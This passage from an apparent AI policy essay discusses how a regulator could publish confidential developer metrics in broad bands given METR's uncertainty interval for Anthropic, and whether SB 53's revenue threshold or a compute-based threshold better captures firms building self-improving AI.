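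Secrecy is a harder problem. A regulator that published detailed figures would reveal the sort of information that Anthropic removed from METR's report. It could instead receive the details in confidence and publish only a broad band, such as "below 1.5", "1.5 to 2" or "above 2". But METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even a team with unusual access could not have confidently chosen between the middle and top bands. The regulator would have to publish the uncertainty along with the band, or companies would put a lot of effort into arguing about which band they belonged in.

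Critics also worry that the same forms and audits would take up a larger share of staff time at smaller developers. SB 53's revenue threshold spares universities and young companies most of this paperwork. It would probably also exempt startups such as Recursive Superintelligence, which exist to build self-improving AI but may have almost no sales. A threshold based on how much computing power a company uses for automated research would fit the purpose better. But the regulator would need to know that amount to decide who has to report, so even exempt companies might have to file a short declaration.
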